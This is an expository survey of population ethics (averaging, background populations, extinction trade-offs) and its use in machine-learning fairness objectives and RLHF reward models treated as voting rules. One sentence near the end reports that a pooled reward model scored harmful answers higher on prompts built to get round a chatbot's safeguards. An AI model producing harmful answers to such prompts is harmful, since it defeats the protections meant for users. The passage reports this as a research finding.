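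Even a background population of a hundred produces strange results under this rule. Suppose each person has welfare 100 and β is still 0.9. Adding one person at 99 lowers the score by almost 1. Also adding people at 200, however many, raises it by less than 0.05, so the additions together still lower the score. Tarsney and Thomas call this the *Snobbish Conclusion* and think it seems crazy, since the added lives are all excellent and average welfare can rise. This is a strong objection to geometric weights, but not to weights that level off above zero.

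### How many lives are in the background

The theorems matter in practice only if real backgrounds are large. About 10¹¹ human beings have ever lived, roughly ten times as many as are alive now. Tarsney and Thomas also count animals, on the assumption that an animal's life can go well or badly for it. They start from a low estimate of 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time and assume that a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, this gives

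$$10^{11}\times 0.1\times 6.6\times 10^{7}=6.6\times 10^{17}$$

mammals. The same calculation for vertebrates, with 10¹³ alive at any time over 500 million years, gives 5 × 10²⁰.

Someone might object that a mouse shouldn't count as much as a human being when we measure the size of a population. Tarsney and Thomas reply that unequal weights conflict with impartiality, and that the background population stays large even with them. If we treat all mammals as mice and weight them by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the estimate falls to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

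The average welfare of these animals is much harder to estimate. Most small animals die young, so the average may be close to zero, perhaps slightly below. Average utilitarianism would then give almost the same verdicts as total utilitarianism. But the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, and if it contains many advanced civilisations, most background lives may be theirs. The average welfare of those lives could be very high or very low.

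### Preventing extinction under averaging

Additive rules usually attach enormous importance to preventing human extinction, because so many people could live in the future. Averaging seems not to, since it gives no weight to the number of people for its own sake. Tarsney and Thomas test this in a 2020 draft. They assume that the present generation has 10¹⁰ people with average welfare 1, and that if it avoids extinction, another 10¹⁷ people will live, roughly as many as if the population stayed at its current size for a billion years. These future people have average welfare 2, and the background lives have average welfare 0. The table compares securing this future with raising the present generation's average from 1 to 1.5.

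| Rule and background | Value of securing the future | Value of helping the present | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no background | 1 | 0.5 | about 2 |
| Averaging, 10¹³ lives | 1.999 | 0.0005 | about 4,000 |
| Averaging, 10²⁰ lives | 0.002 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 40 million |
| Critical-level sum, c = 0 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁹ | 40 million |

With no background, the present generation is the whole population if extinction happens, so raising its welfare has a large effect on the average. With 10¹³ background lives, the present generation is only a thousandth of that population, but the future people would still outnumber everyone else and bring the average close to 2. The ratio then depends almost entirely on the size of the background, and a future a thousand times larger would barely increase it. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of future people, as it does under an additive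 rule, only when the background outnumbers them too.

In the published version, Tarsney and Thomas instead ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to slightly reduce the probability of extinction, which starts at one half. The exchange rates are about 2, 4,000 and 20 million welfare points per person per unit of probability. Reducing the probability by one in a billion is therefore worth 0.02 points for everyone now alive if there are 10²⁰ background lives, compared with two billionths of a point if there are none.

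The low figure for averaging without a background depends on how we frame the trade-off. The draft also gives a figure for how far the present generation's welfare could fall, from 1.5, before securing the future stopped being worthwhile. Under averaging, that figure is 5 million points per person even with no background, because the present generation would be such a small share of everyone who ever lived that its misery would barely lower the average. So even without a background, averaging does not reliably protect present people from being sacrificed for a vast future population.

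The background can also determine whether survival is good. Suppose the future people would have welfare 0.5. With no background, securing their existence lowers the average from 1 to about 0.5. With 10¹³ lives at zero, it raises the average from 0.001 to about 0.5. But if the background consisted mostly of alien civilisations with average welfare 5, adding people even at 2 would make the outcome worse. The theorems support the claim that extinction matters enormously under averaging, but whether it is bad depends on the background's average welfare, which nobody knows.

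Even a background population made up only of past humans can affect population policy. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that average and total utilitarians disagree less about such policy than textbooks suggest, because future people will probably be better off than past people. Suppose 100 past people had welfare 10. Adding 100 future people at 50 gives an overall average of 30, while adding 300 at 45 gives 36.25. Average utilitarians would therefore favour the larger future, even though the people in it are worse off than those in the smaller one.

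### The Repugnant Conclusion for additions

People often adopt averaging to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. When nobody else exists, averaging ranks ten people at welfare level 10 above any number of people at level 1. But suppose we add either the ten people or a group of 101 people at level 1 to an unaffected population at level zero. With a critical level of zero, the two groups' critical-level sums are 100 and 101. Averaging also favours the larger group once the background population exceeds 9,090 people.

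The same happens no matter how good the first group's lives are and how close to zero the second group's welfare is, as long as the second group and the background are large enough. Budolfson and Spears prove this for a wide family of rules that includes the total, average, critical-level and variable-value rules, with or without extra weight for the worse off. It holds no matter how many terrible lives come with the barely good ones.

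Averaging can go further than total utilitarianism here and favour adding bad lives over excellent ones. If the background's average is −1, ten people at 10 have a critical-level sum of 110, and 221 people at −0.5 have a sum of 110.5. With a large enough background, averaging therefore favours adding the 221 people. If the background's average is above zero, averaging can instead favour adding bad lives over a larger number of good ones, as in the earlier case of the ten people. A separable rule with a fixed critical level has at most one of these two problems.

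Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion shouldn't count against any rule, since every plausible rule implies some version of it. They assume that unaffected people make no difference to how repugnant a choice is. Someone who rejects separability can dispute this. In the original case we give up a world where everyone has an excellent life, but when thousands of unaffected people are at zero welfare, no such world was available. But this defence gives averaging little practical advantage, because every real choice has a background population.

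### Manipulating the background

The total utilitarians in Andromeda, from the first section, exploit this dependence to influence what the average utilitarians in the Milky Way do. Suppose the universe so far contains 1,000 people with welfare 50. Adding ten people with welfare 30 would lower the average from 50 to about 49.8, so the average utilitarians wouldn't add them. If the Andromedans first create a million people with welfare 0, the average utilitarians would add the ten, because doing so would raise the average from about 0.04995 to 0.05025.

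The Andromedans have lowered the average from 50 to 0.05, which is a catastrophe by the standards of averaging. The people in the Milky Way gave them a reason to do this by accepting averaging. The people in the Milky Way can't retaliate in the same way, because nothing they create there would change how a separable rule ranks the Andromedans' options.

Tarsney and Thomas also explain why such manipulation might be difficult. Egalitarian rules depend on the whole distribution of welfare, so influencing their verdicts could require creating lives at many levels of welfare, which may take more resources than creating bland ones. If an enormous background population already exists elsewhere, even quintillions of new animals may hardly change its average. Tarsney and Thomas don't regard the problem as a strong objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way. That seems right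 for two distant galaxies. The problem would be more serious if a rival could create the lives with few resources or forge convincing evidence of them.

### Counting only the people we can still affect

A defender of averaging could try to avoid all this by having each agent average welfare only over the lives in its causal future, the part of the universe that its actions could still influence. The average would then exclude ancient Egyptians and distant aliens.

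Tarsney and Thomas use an argument they credit to Rabinowicz to show how agents who follow this rule can defeat their own purposes. The first agent must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before the second agent acts, or one person at −1, who will live later. The second agent must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. Both agents know all of this, and both average over the people still in their causal future.

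| First choice | Second choice | Average for the first agent | Average for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0, earlier | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at 0, earlier | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1, later | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at −1, later | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the first agent creates the person at 0, that life is over by the time the second agent acts, so the second agent chooses one person at 6. If the first agent creates the person at −1, the second agent chooses three people at 5 to dilute the bad life. The first agent foresees this and creates the bad life, because 3.5 is better than 3. Yet both agents would rank the outcome in the first row above the one they bring about.

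Total utilitarians wouldn't have this problem. The second agent would create three people at 5 either way, since the earlier life adds the same amount to both options, and the first agent would create the person at 0. The average utilitarians could reach the same outcome if the second agent made a binding promise to create the three people, but once the earlier person had died, their rule would favour breaking the promise.

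The restriction is also hard to justify. We have good reason to do what would make the world better, but it is unclear why we should raise one region's average if doing so makes the world as a whole worse by the same standard.

The restriction doesn't remove the large background either. Most of our choices will affect which wild animals are born over the next century, but will hardly change how many there are at each level of welfare. Under anonymity, only those numbers matter, so we can treat the animals as background even if their identities change. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that they include at least 10¹² mammals. If their average welfare is zero and the other assumptions about extinction stay the same, the exchange rate is still about 400, rather than 2.

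### Infinite populations

If the universe contains infinitely many people and we can affect only finitely many of them, it is natural to apply the limiting rule exactly. An average utilitarian would then compare options by critical-level sums over the people affected, with the critical level set at the average welfare of the infinite background population. That average may not be well defined. If infinitely many people have welfare 0 and infinitely many have welfare 10, we can list them so that the running average approaches any number we choose between 0 and 10. Tarsney and Thomas mention a proposal to average over larger and larger regions of space and time, which works only if the average converges to the same value wherever we start.

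Summing differences in welfare avoids the need for an average. If the same people exist in both outcomes, we subtract each person's welfare in one from their welfare in the other and add up the results. Unaffected people contribute zero, however many there are. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, prove that no ranking that meets three conditions can compare more outcomes than the ranking based on this sum. The ranking must satisfy strong Pareto. It must also stay the same when we relabel people in the same way in both outcomes, and when we mix both outcomes with a third in the same proportions by averaging each person's welfare levels. The theorem assumes that each outcome contains only finitely many different levels of welfare.

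Some outcomes remain incomparable. Suppose one outcome gives welfare 1 to everyone in an infinite group A and 0 to everyone else, while another does the same for a separate infinite group B. Swapping the two groups turns each outcome into the other, so neither can be better. They can't be equally good either. If they were, lowering one member of A to 0 would make the first outcome worse than the second. But the rest of A would still be infinite and could be swapped with B in the same way, so neither outcome could be better.

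The additive approach therefore carries over to infinite populations, but only as a partial ranking. The theorem assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't determine a critical level. Goodman and Lederman leave open whether a similar result holds for egalitarian rankings.

### When the size of the background is uncertain

Averaging can give better verdicts under risk when there is a large background population that we know about. In the earlier case where Ann's existence depended on a coin toss, expected average welfare favoured the prospect that was worse for Bob. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, show that it can even favour a prospect that is worse for everyone affected. If we add 100 unaffected people at zero to Bob's case, the prospect that is better for him has the higher expected average, 0.054 compared with 0.044. More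 generally, the limit theorems cover differences in value as well as rankings, so they extend to the expected value of prospects with finitely many outcomes, provided that the background is certain to be large enough and to have the right average.

We don't have that certainty, and when acts are ranked by expected average welfare, even a small chance of a small background can determine the ranking. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme example, in which an agent assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to being the only mind in existence and otherwise expects 10¹⁸ lives. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others. Helping the others raises expected average welfare by about 10⁻¹², while helping herself raises it by about 10⁻⁹, because her one unit raises the average by a full unit if nobody else exists.

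The same effect greatly reduces the largest figure for extinction. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the background contains 10²⁰ lives and a 1% chance that it contains only 10¹³, perhaps because we aren't sure how much animals should count. Under expected averages, securing the future is about 4,400 times as important as helping the present, rather than 40 million times, because the 1% possibility accounts for nearly all of the expected benefit to the present generation.

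If we instead divide expected total welfare by expected population size, the ratio goes back to about 40 million, because the larger background dominates the expected size. But this rule can favour a prospect whose average is lower whichever way a coin lands. Suppose the first prospect creates one person at 10 on heads and a hundred people at 1 on tails. The second creates a hundred people at 9 on heads and one person at 0 on tails. The first has the higher average in both cases, yet the rule favours the second, by 8.9 to 1.1. How closely averaging follows an additive rule in practice therefore depends on which rule for risk we adopt, and each has a serious flaw.

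## Welfare objectives for systems that serve many users

Developers usually train a prediction model to minimize its average error across all users. A model can have a low average error and still serve a small group very badly. To prevent this, developers can measure results separately for each user or group, combine them using an aggregation rule, and train the model on the combined score. These results, such as accuracy, rewards or human ratings, are only proxies for welfare. They measure how well the system serves people, not how well their lives go, so a rich user who gets poor service counts as badly off.

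### Cousins's theory of malfare

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Cousins starts from each group's average loss and calls the overall harm *malfare*. The first axioms apply to losses the conditions that led to the power family: strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity, separability and scale invariance. Cousins adds two axioms about the scale of the score: multiplying every loss by some number multiplies malfare by the same number, and if every group's loss is 1, malfare is 1. Only the *power means* satisfy them all:

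$$M_p=\Big(\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where ℓᵢ is the average loss of group i and qᵢ is its weight, such as its share of the population. A further axiom says that evening out losses around the same average must not increase malfare, which requires p to be at least 1. At p = 1 malfare is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the loss of the worst-served group.

Suppose one model gives two equally large groups losses of 0.10 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.24 and 0.28. The first model has the lower average loss (0.25 against 0.26), but the second has lower malfare at p = 2 (0.26 against 0.29).

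When we turn losses into benefits by subtracting them from a constant, and then maximise a welfare function, the choice of constant can decide which model wins. If we subtract from 1 and multiply the two groups' benefits, the second model wins by 0.547 to 0.540. If we subtract from 10, the first wins by 95.04 to 94.87. Cousins shows that as the constant grows, every power mean with a finite p approaches the plain average, so the priority for the worse-served group disappears.

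Cousins also considers requiring the score itself to be a sum, and finds this axiom "rather heavy-handed". The objection concerns the score's numerical value, since the axioms already include separability and every power mean therefore ranks models in the same way as some sum. Cousins prefers the power mean because guarantees in learning theory say that a score will be within some margin of the best possible, which means little if the scale of the score varies wildly. Suppose every group's loss is 0.1 under one model and 0.2 under another. The power means are also 0.1 and 0.2, but the sums of eighth powers are both far below 0.001, so a margin of 0.01 is too wide to distinguish them.

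For a given model with losses between 0 and 1, m examples from each of g groups are enough to estimate malfare to within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2g/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any p of at least 1. With five groups and 1,000 examples from each, the error is at most about 0.05 with 95% probability. Nash welfare is much harder to estimate. Suppose one group always gets a benefit of 1, and members of another get 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The geometric mean of the groups' average benefits is 0.1. But there is a 37% chance that 100 examples from the second group will all be zeros, and the estimate will then be 0. The estimated average would be wrong by only 0.005.

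Training also involves choosing among many models. Cousins calls a class of models *fair-PAC learnable* (from "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can, with high probability, find a model whose malfare is within any chosen margin of the lowest in the class, using an amount of data that doesn't depend on p or the data's distribution. For many standard problems, including classification into a finite number of categories, every PAC-learnable class is also fair-PAC learnable. Cousins left open whether this is true for all problems.

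Reweighting the groups and minimising average loss isn't a general substitute. If one group always wants answer a and an equally large group always wants b, almost any choice of weights gives everyone a or everyone b. Only exactly equal weights allow an even split, but they make every other split equally good.

Cousins tested the approach on a dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, in which 85% of the people were white. As p rose from 1 to 32, training losses generally rose for white and Asian-Pacific Islander people and fell for the other three racial groups. Black people, almost 10% of the data, benefited at lower values of p, while Native Americans, about 1%, benefited mainly at high values. But as p rose, the model also increasingly overfitted the small groups' training data. A high p makes the result depend on the groups the developer has the least data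 on.

Later work has continued to use this family of objectives. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) also generally accepts the family's endpoints, which are the plain average and the worst group's result. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists the family among the objectives for policies that must be fair to several participants.

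### Comparing the main objectives

Developers who want more than a good average mostly maximise the worst-off user's result, the generalised Gini function or Nash welfare. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists all three objectives. The generalised Gini function weights users' results by rank, with the largest weights on the worst off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it partly for its simplicity, and notes that changing the weights yields several other rules.

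| Objective | Can an unaffected user change the choice? | When does a newcomer raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | If their result is above zero |
| Mean | No | If they do better than the average |
| Worst user's result | Yes, by turning a preference into a tie | Never |
| Gini weights | Yes, by reversing the ranking | Depends on their rank and on the weights for the larger group |
| Nash welfare as a geometric mean | Only at zero, where all options tie | If they do better than the geometric mean |
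| Nash welfare as a product | Only at zero, where all options tie | If their result is above 1 |

With Gini weights, a newcomer can also change a choice that doesn't affect them. In the running example, option A gives Ann 2 and Bob 12, and option B gives them 5 and 7. If they are the only users and the weights are 2 and 1, B scores 17 and A scores 16, so B is chosen. If Cleo joins, gets 20 under either option, and the weights become 3, 2 and 1, A is chosen, as in the earlier table.

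In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested whether Nash welfare is unaffected by the unit used to measure each user's welfare. Their simulated world had an agent collect gold, gems and swords. When they raised the value of swords, an agent that maximised a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems, while an agent trained on Nash welfare kept collecting roughly the same mix.

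When the set of users can change, the product depends on the unit in which we measure help. Admitting a newcomer who gets half an hour of useful help halves the product if we measure in hours, but multiplies it by 30 if we measure in minutes. The geometric mean avoids this, but a newcomer who benefits from the system can lower it just by benefiting less than others do. A user at zero reduces both measures to zero, so Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each user's total before taking logarithms, which makes the unit matter again.

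### When users can leave

The mean and the sum of users' welfare rank outcomes the same way when the group of users is fixed, but they can rank them differently when the system's actions affect who uses it. Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of 2,000 users and is right for 90% of one half and 70% of the other. If 500 users from the second half leave, average accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but the number of correct predictions falls from 1,600 to 1,250.

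Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, prove that this happens quite generally. They assume that groups grow or shrink according to how accurate the model is for them. If the developer never retrains the model, average accuracy can't fall in the long run, and eventually only the group with the highest accuracy remains. With unlimited data and computing power, retraining the model on the remaining users doesn't prevent this, because a mixed population is unstable. Some imperfections of training, such as limited data, can make it stable. Where several groups do survive, the model is equally accurate for all of them. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment, since the groups that the model served badly may already have gone.

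*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) proposed minimising the worst-served group's loss at each round of training, so that fewer of its members leave. This is a sensible rule for each round, but as a long-run objective it has the same flaw as the mean, because the score also improves if the worst-served group leaves altogether. According to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), common fairness constraints can make a group's share of users shrink faster if they equalise something other than what drives people away.

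A system that maximises the sum of its users' welfare gains nothing by driving away people who benefit, but it can still lower the long-run total by considering only current users. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models a video platform whose objective is total viewer satisfaction. Creators make more videos when they get more views, and videos improve as the pool of creators grows. In a simulation, a short-sighted policy that always recommended what current viewers would like best concentrated views on a few groups of creators. Other creators left, and total satisfaction was lower in the long run than under random recommendations. The paper divides a policy's shortfall into *policy regret*, the loss from recommending badly to the present population, and *population regret*, the loss from having the wrong population. The short-sighted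 policy reduces only policy regret. A policy that forecast the future population did better than both the short-sighted and random policies in several simulations, some based on real viewing data.

A sum over users is misleading too, because people who don't join a platform, unlike people who are never born, still have some level of welfare. Suppose someone would get 5 from the system and 6 from a rival. Attracting them adds 5 to the sum but leaves them worse off by 1. The better objective covers everyone who might use the system, including those who don't. Their number is fixed, so the mean and the sum rank options the same way again, and a user's departure can improve the score only if it benefits someone. Developers then have to estimate how well people fare elsewhere, but under an additive rule they need to do this only for people whose use of the system depends on the developers' choice.

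### Why the system may have to remember what users received

In *reinforcement learning*, a system uses the rewards that follow its actions to learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If the objective is the sum of rewards, those already received add the same amount to the total whatever the system does next, so the policy can ignore them. The objective is in effect separable across time, and standard methods rely on this to break a long problem into single steps.

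If a welfare objective uses a curved function of each user's long-run total, the best action can depend on the rewards users have already received. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions, which bring two users rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). Multiplying the two users' rewards gives 9, 16 and 9, so the even split is best. If the first user has already received 2, the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). The products are then 11, 24 and 27, so the action that favours the second user is best. This doesn't violate separability across persons, since the past rewards belong to someone the choice affects.

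The usual remedy is to include each user's running total in the description of the situation, and to reward every action by how much it raises the welfare function. These increases add up to the final welfare, so standard methods work again. The problem becomes much larger, though, because the system has to track one more quantity for each user. Under an additive rule, it can stop tracking the total of anyone whom no remaining decision affects, but under Gini weights it has to keep that total because it may still determine how the others rank.

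A system that remembers past rewards can achieve much higher Nash welfare than one that doesn't. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The system must then give 1 to everyone except one person. If it remembers who has already received 1, it can leave that person out, and everyone ends up with 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right person with probability 1/n, and otherwise someone ends up with nothing. Expected Nash welfare is therefore 1 with memory and 1/n without it. In their simulated taxi service, a policy that tracked past rewards also achieved higher Nash welfare and a higher average than one that used the same learned estimates without tracking them.

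Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether developers can add fairness after training. They trained agents to maximize the total reward from harvesting four crops, then adjusted the finished policies with a separate network that took account of past rewards and estimated Gini welfare. For comparison, they trained other agents on Gini welfare from the start. The table gives average rewards over five runs with PPO, a common training algorithm.

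| Method | Total | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Trained on the sum, then adjusted | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Training on Gini welfare raised the worst crop from almost nothing to 52 but reduced the total by 31%. The adjustment barely helped the worst crop but raised the total, which suggests that the original agent hadn't fully maximized the total, as it was trained to do. Gini training was unreliable, though, and with two other algorithms it left the worst crop at 0.05 or less. The adjustment worked better in a simulation with two endangered species, where it produced the highest minimum populations. These results show that choosing a fair objective doesn't ensure that training will achieve it, but they don't show how well the methods would serve people.

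### Balance in every run or only on average

When results are uncertain, developers can apply the welfare function to the users' expected totals, which gives the *welfare of expected returns*. Or they can apply it to the totals in each possible run and average the results, which gives *expected welfare*. In the example from Kim and colleagues, choosing at random between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each user an expected total of 5. The product of these expectations is 25, higher than the 16 from the even split of (4, 4). But the product in every run is only 9, so the even split has higher expected welfare. When the welfare function is additive, the choice between these two objectives is the earlier dispute between ex ante and ex post prioritarianism.

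Kim and colleagues trained both kinds of policy for a simulated taxi that served two groups of passengers, and compared them over 100 episodes. The policy for expected welfare served both groups in each episode. The policy for the welfare of expected returns served only one group per episode, and which group it served varied between episodes. After the taxi had served the first group three times, the expected-welfare policy switched to the second group, while the other policy stayed with the first.

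*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends expected welfare if a single run matters most, and the welfare of expected returns if the system will run many times and rewards accumulate. The choice also depends on whether each run serves the same people. If two users go through the example twice, taking turns gives them 10 each, while two even splits give them 8 each. But if every run serves different people, taking turns leaves half of them with 1, and a stranger's gain in another run doesn't compensate them.

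It isn't always clear which objective a method pursues. Siddique and colleagues set out to maximise the welfare of expected returns, but the theorem behind their method concerns expected welfare. When the welfare function is curved, the two objectives can favour different policies.

Power means are equally distributed equivalents, so their expected values can depend on strangers, as explained earlier, and even on whether a stranger is present. Suppose Ann can have 7 for sure or an even chance of 1 or 16. If she is the only user, the geometric mean is just her own result, and the gamble is better, by 8.5 to 7. If Cleo is also a user, with any fixed positive result, the system compares the expected square roots of Ann's results, and the sure option is better, by 2.65 to 2.5. The sure option has the higher expected sum of logarithms whether or not Cleo is a user. Cousins avoids the problem by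 applying power means to each group's expected loss. But in reinforcement learning with expected welfare, this dependence on strangers is a good reason to prefer the additive form that Cousins found heavy-handed.

### Local decisions, shared capacity and fairness between groups

With an additive objective, a system can compare gains to two users using only those users' totals. Under a sum of logarithms, a small gain to a user with a total of 2 counts five times as much as the same gain to a user with 10, whatever other users have. With Gini weights, the comparison also depends on how the two rank among all users. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) adds a term to the objective that lets each agent estimate locally how its actions benefit others. If the objective is a sum of logarithms, computing such a term requires only the recipient's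 own total.

Copies of a system are also more consistent with each other under an additive rule. In the running example with Gini weights, a copy that serves only Ann and Bob chooses B, while a copy that also serves Cleo chooses A. Copies that each maximise the average welfare of their own users can disagree about whether helping the same newcomer is an improvement. Copies that maximise the sum of welfare agree in both cases.

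Local decisions aren't always independent, though. Copies may share mistakes, which an expected sum doesn't penalise, and they may share limited computing time or staff. If two users share 12 hours of help, and each person's result is the number of hours they get, maximising the sum of the logarithms of their results gives them 6 hours each. If a third user joins, everyone gets 4. This is compatible with separability because the newcomer takes hours from the others, so they are affected.

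The copies do need to coordinate, but one number can be enough. A coordinator can set a minimum gain per hour, and each copy helps its users until another hour would add less than that to the sum. In the example, the minimum rises from 1/6 to 1/4 when the third user joins. This method isn't unique to additive rules, since a coordinator could maximise the worst user's result by announcing a target level for everyone. Shared capacity is thus a weak objection to separability, but it also weakens the practical argument for separability.

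Fairness between groups is a more serious objection. A sum over individuals gives the same score whether ten badly served users are scattered across the population or all belong to one minority. Cousins's method can score the two cases differently because it averages losses within each group before applying the curve, but it is then separable between groups and not between individuals.

Suppose Ann and Bob belong to different groups of two, each has a loss of 0.3, and we can lower either loss by 0.1. If the other member of Ann's group has a loss of 0.5 and the other member of Bob's has 0.1, helping Ann reduces malfare at p = 2 more than helping Bob does. If those two people swap losses, helping Bob reduces it more. This dependence on another person's loss is reasonable if the groups reflect a history of discrimination and poor service adds to it. It is much harder to defend if a developer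 has sorted users by postcode or subscription plan, because redrawing the groups could then change who gets help without changing how well the system serves anyone.

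## Learning one objective from many people's judgements

The objectives in the previous section require a measure of how well a system serves each user. Developers of language models rarely have one, so they show raters two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The developer pools these choices, fits a *reward model* that scores answers, and tunes the language model towards higher-scoring answers while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. This method is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

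*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared view. If raters really want different things, a developer who fits a single score to their choices is also choosing a rule for combining their preferences.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that a rater will prefer answer y to answer z with probability

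$$\sigma(r(y)-r(z)),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where r is the score. A lead of one point means that 73% of raters should choose y. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score at all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the scores then rank answers by *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the answers. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate must equal its actual one:

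$$\frac1m\sum_{z}\sigma(r(y)-r(z))=\frac1m\sum_{z}P(y\succ z).$$

Here m is the number of answers, P(y ≻ z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and an answer ties with itself. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with y's score, so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

Borda counts are additive across raters, but they add up places in people's rankings instead of welfare. Each rater contributes the share of answers that they like less than the one being scored. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes, and leaving the grant out is worth 1 to each of them, while mentioning it is worth 20 to each of the other users. Mentioning it has an average value of 4, against 0.8 for leaving it out, but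 80% of ratings favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores that answer higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

Pooling can also mix different criteria. In one dataset, some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, compared with under 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings.

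### Separability for voters

In voting terms, separability becomes two conditions. The first is that a voter who is indifferent between two options shouldn't decide between them. The second, which voting theorists call *consistency*, is that if one group ranks A at least as high as B, and another group with different members ranks A above B, the two groups together must rank A above B. Consistency implies the first condition for any rule that would rank A and B equally if the indifferent voter were the only one. That voter then counts as a group of one that ranks A and B equally, so adding them to a group that ranks A above B can't change that group's ranking.

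Consistency is almost enough to make a voting rule additive. A *scoring rule* gives each option points for its place on each ballot and adds them up. With three options, Borda gives 2, 1 and 0 points, while plurality voting gives 1, 0 and 0. According to *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017), John Smith and Peyton Young proved in the 1970s that scoring rules are the only ways of ranking options that satisfy symmetry, consistency and continuity. Symmetry means the names of voters and options don't matter. Continuity means, roughly, that enough copies of one group will outweigh any other group.

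The idea behind the theorem is geometric. By symmetry, we can describe an electorate by how many voters submit each possible ranking. If two electorates both rank A at least as high as B, consistency requires the combined electorate to do so too. The electorates that favour A and those that favour B therefore each fill a convex region, and continuity makes the boundary between the regions flat. A flat boundary corresponds to a linear equation, so every ballot adds a fixed amount for or against A. Like the theorem for fixed populations, this one leaves a choice open, because it allows any set of points for the places in a ranking.

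*Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) distinguishes consistency from a weaker condition, *reinforcement*, which applies only when two groups of voters produce the same complete ranking. Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, satisfies reinforcement but not consistency. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* uses "reinforcement" for a much stronger condition on scoring procedures, which requires their numerical scores to add up when electorates combine.

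### When an indifferent rater can decide

Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Dave ranks them C, A, B. If each of them compares every pair, each answer wins three comparisons. Cleo and Eve, who like A and B equally and prefer both to C, then do the same. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, A and B each rise to six wins and stay level. So when comparisons are balanced, raters who are indifferent between two answers can't change which of them ranks higher.

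This depends on how the developer processes the ratings. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair to a majority verdict. The resulting rule, named after A. H. Copeland, ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Without Cleo and Eve, A, B and C win one contest each. When Cleo and Eve are included, A beats C by three votes to two and still beats B, so A wins two contests and B only one. Cleo and Eve have therefore put A ahead of B, although neither of them prefers one to the other. Forced choices can have the same effect. If the interface doesn't allow ties and Cleo settles them by always picking the longer answer, her choice counts as much as a real preference.

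Uneven sampling is a more common problem, because most raters see only a few pairs. Suppose nobody compares A with B. Raters prefer A to C in 6 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 5 of 10, so A gets the higher score. Three new raters like A and B equally and prefer both to C, but the developer shows them only B and C. B has now won 8 of 13 comparisons, or 62%, compared with 60% for A, so B gets the higher score.

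Pooling ratings from groups that agree can also reverse their shared ranking. In the first group, A beats C in 9 of 10 ratings and B beats C in 80 of 100. In the second, A beats C in 30 of 100 and B beats C in 2 of 10. A reward model trained on either group alone would rank A above B. In the pooled data, A wins 39 of 110 comparisons and B wins 82 of 110, so B ranks far higher. This happens because most of A's ratings came from the second group, which likes C more, while most of B's came from the first.

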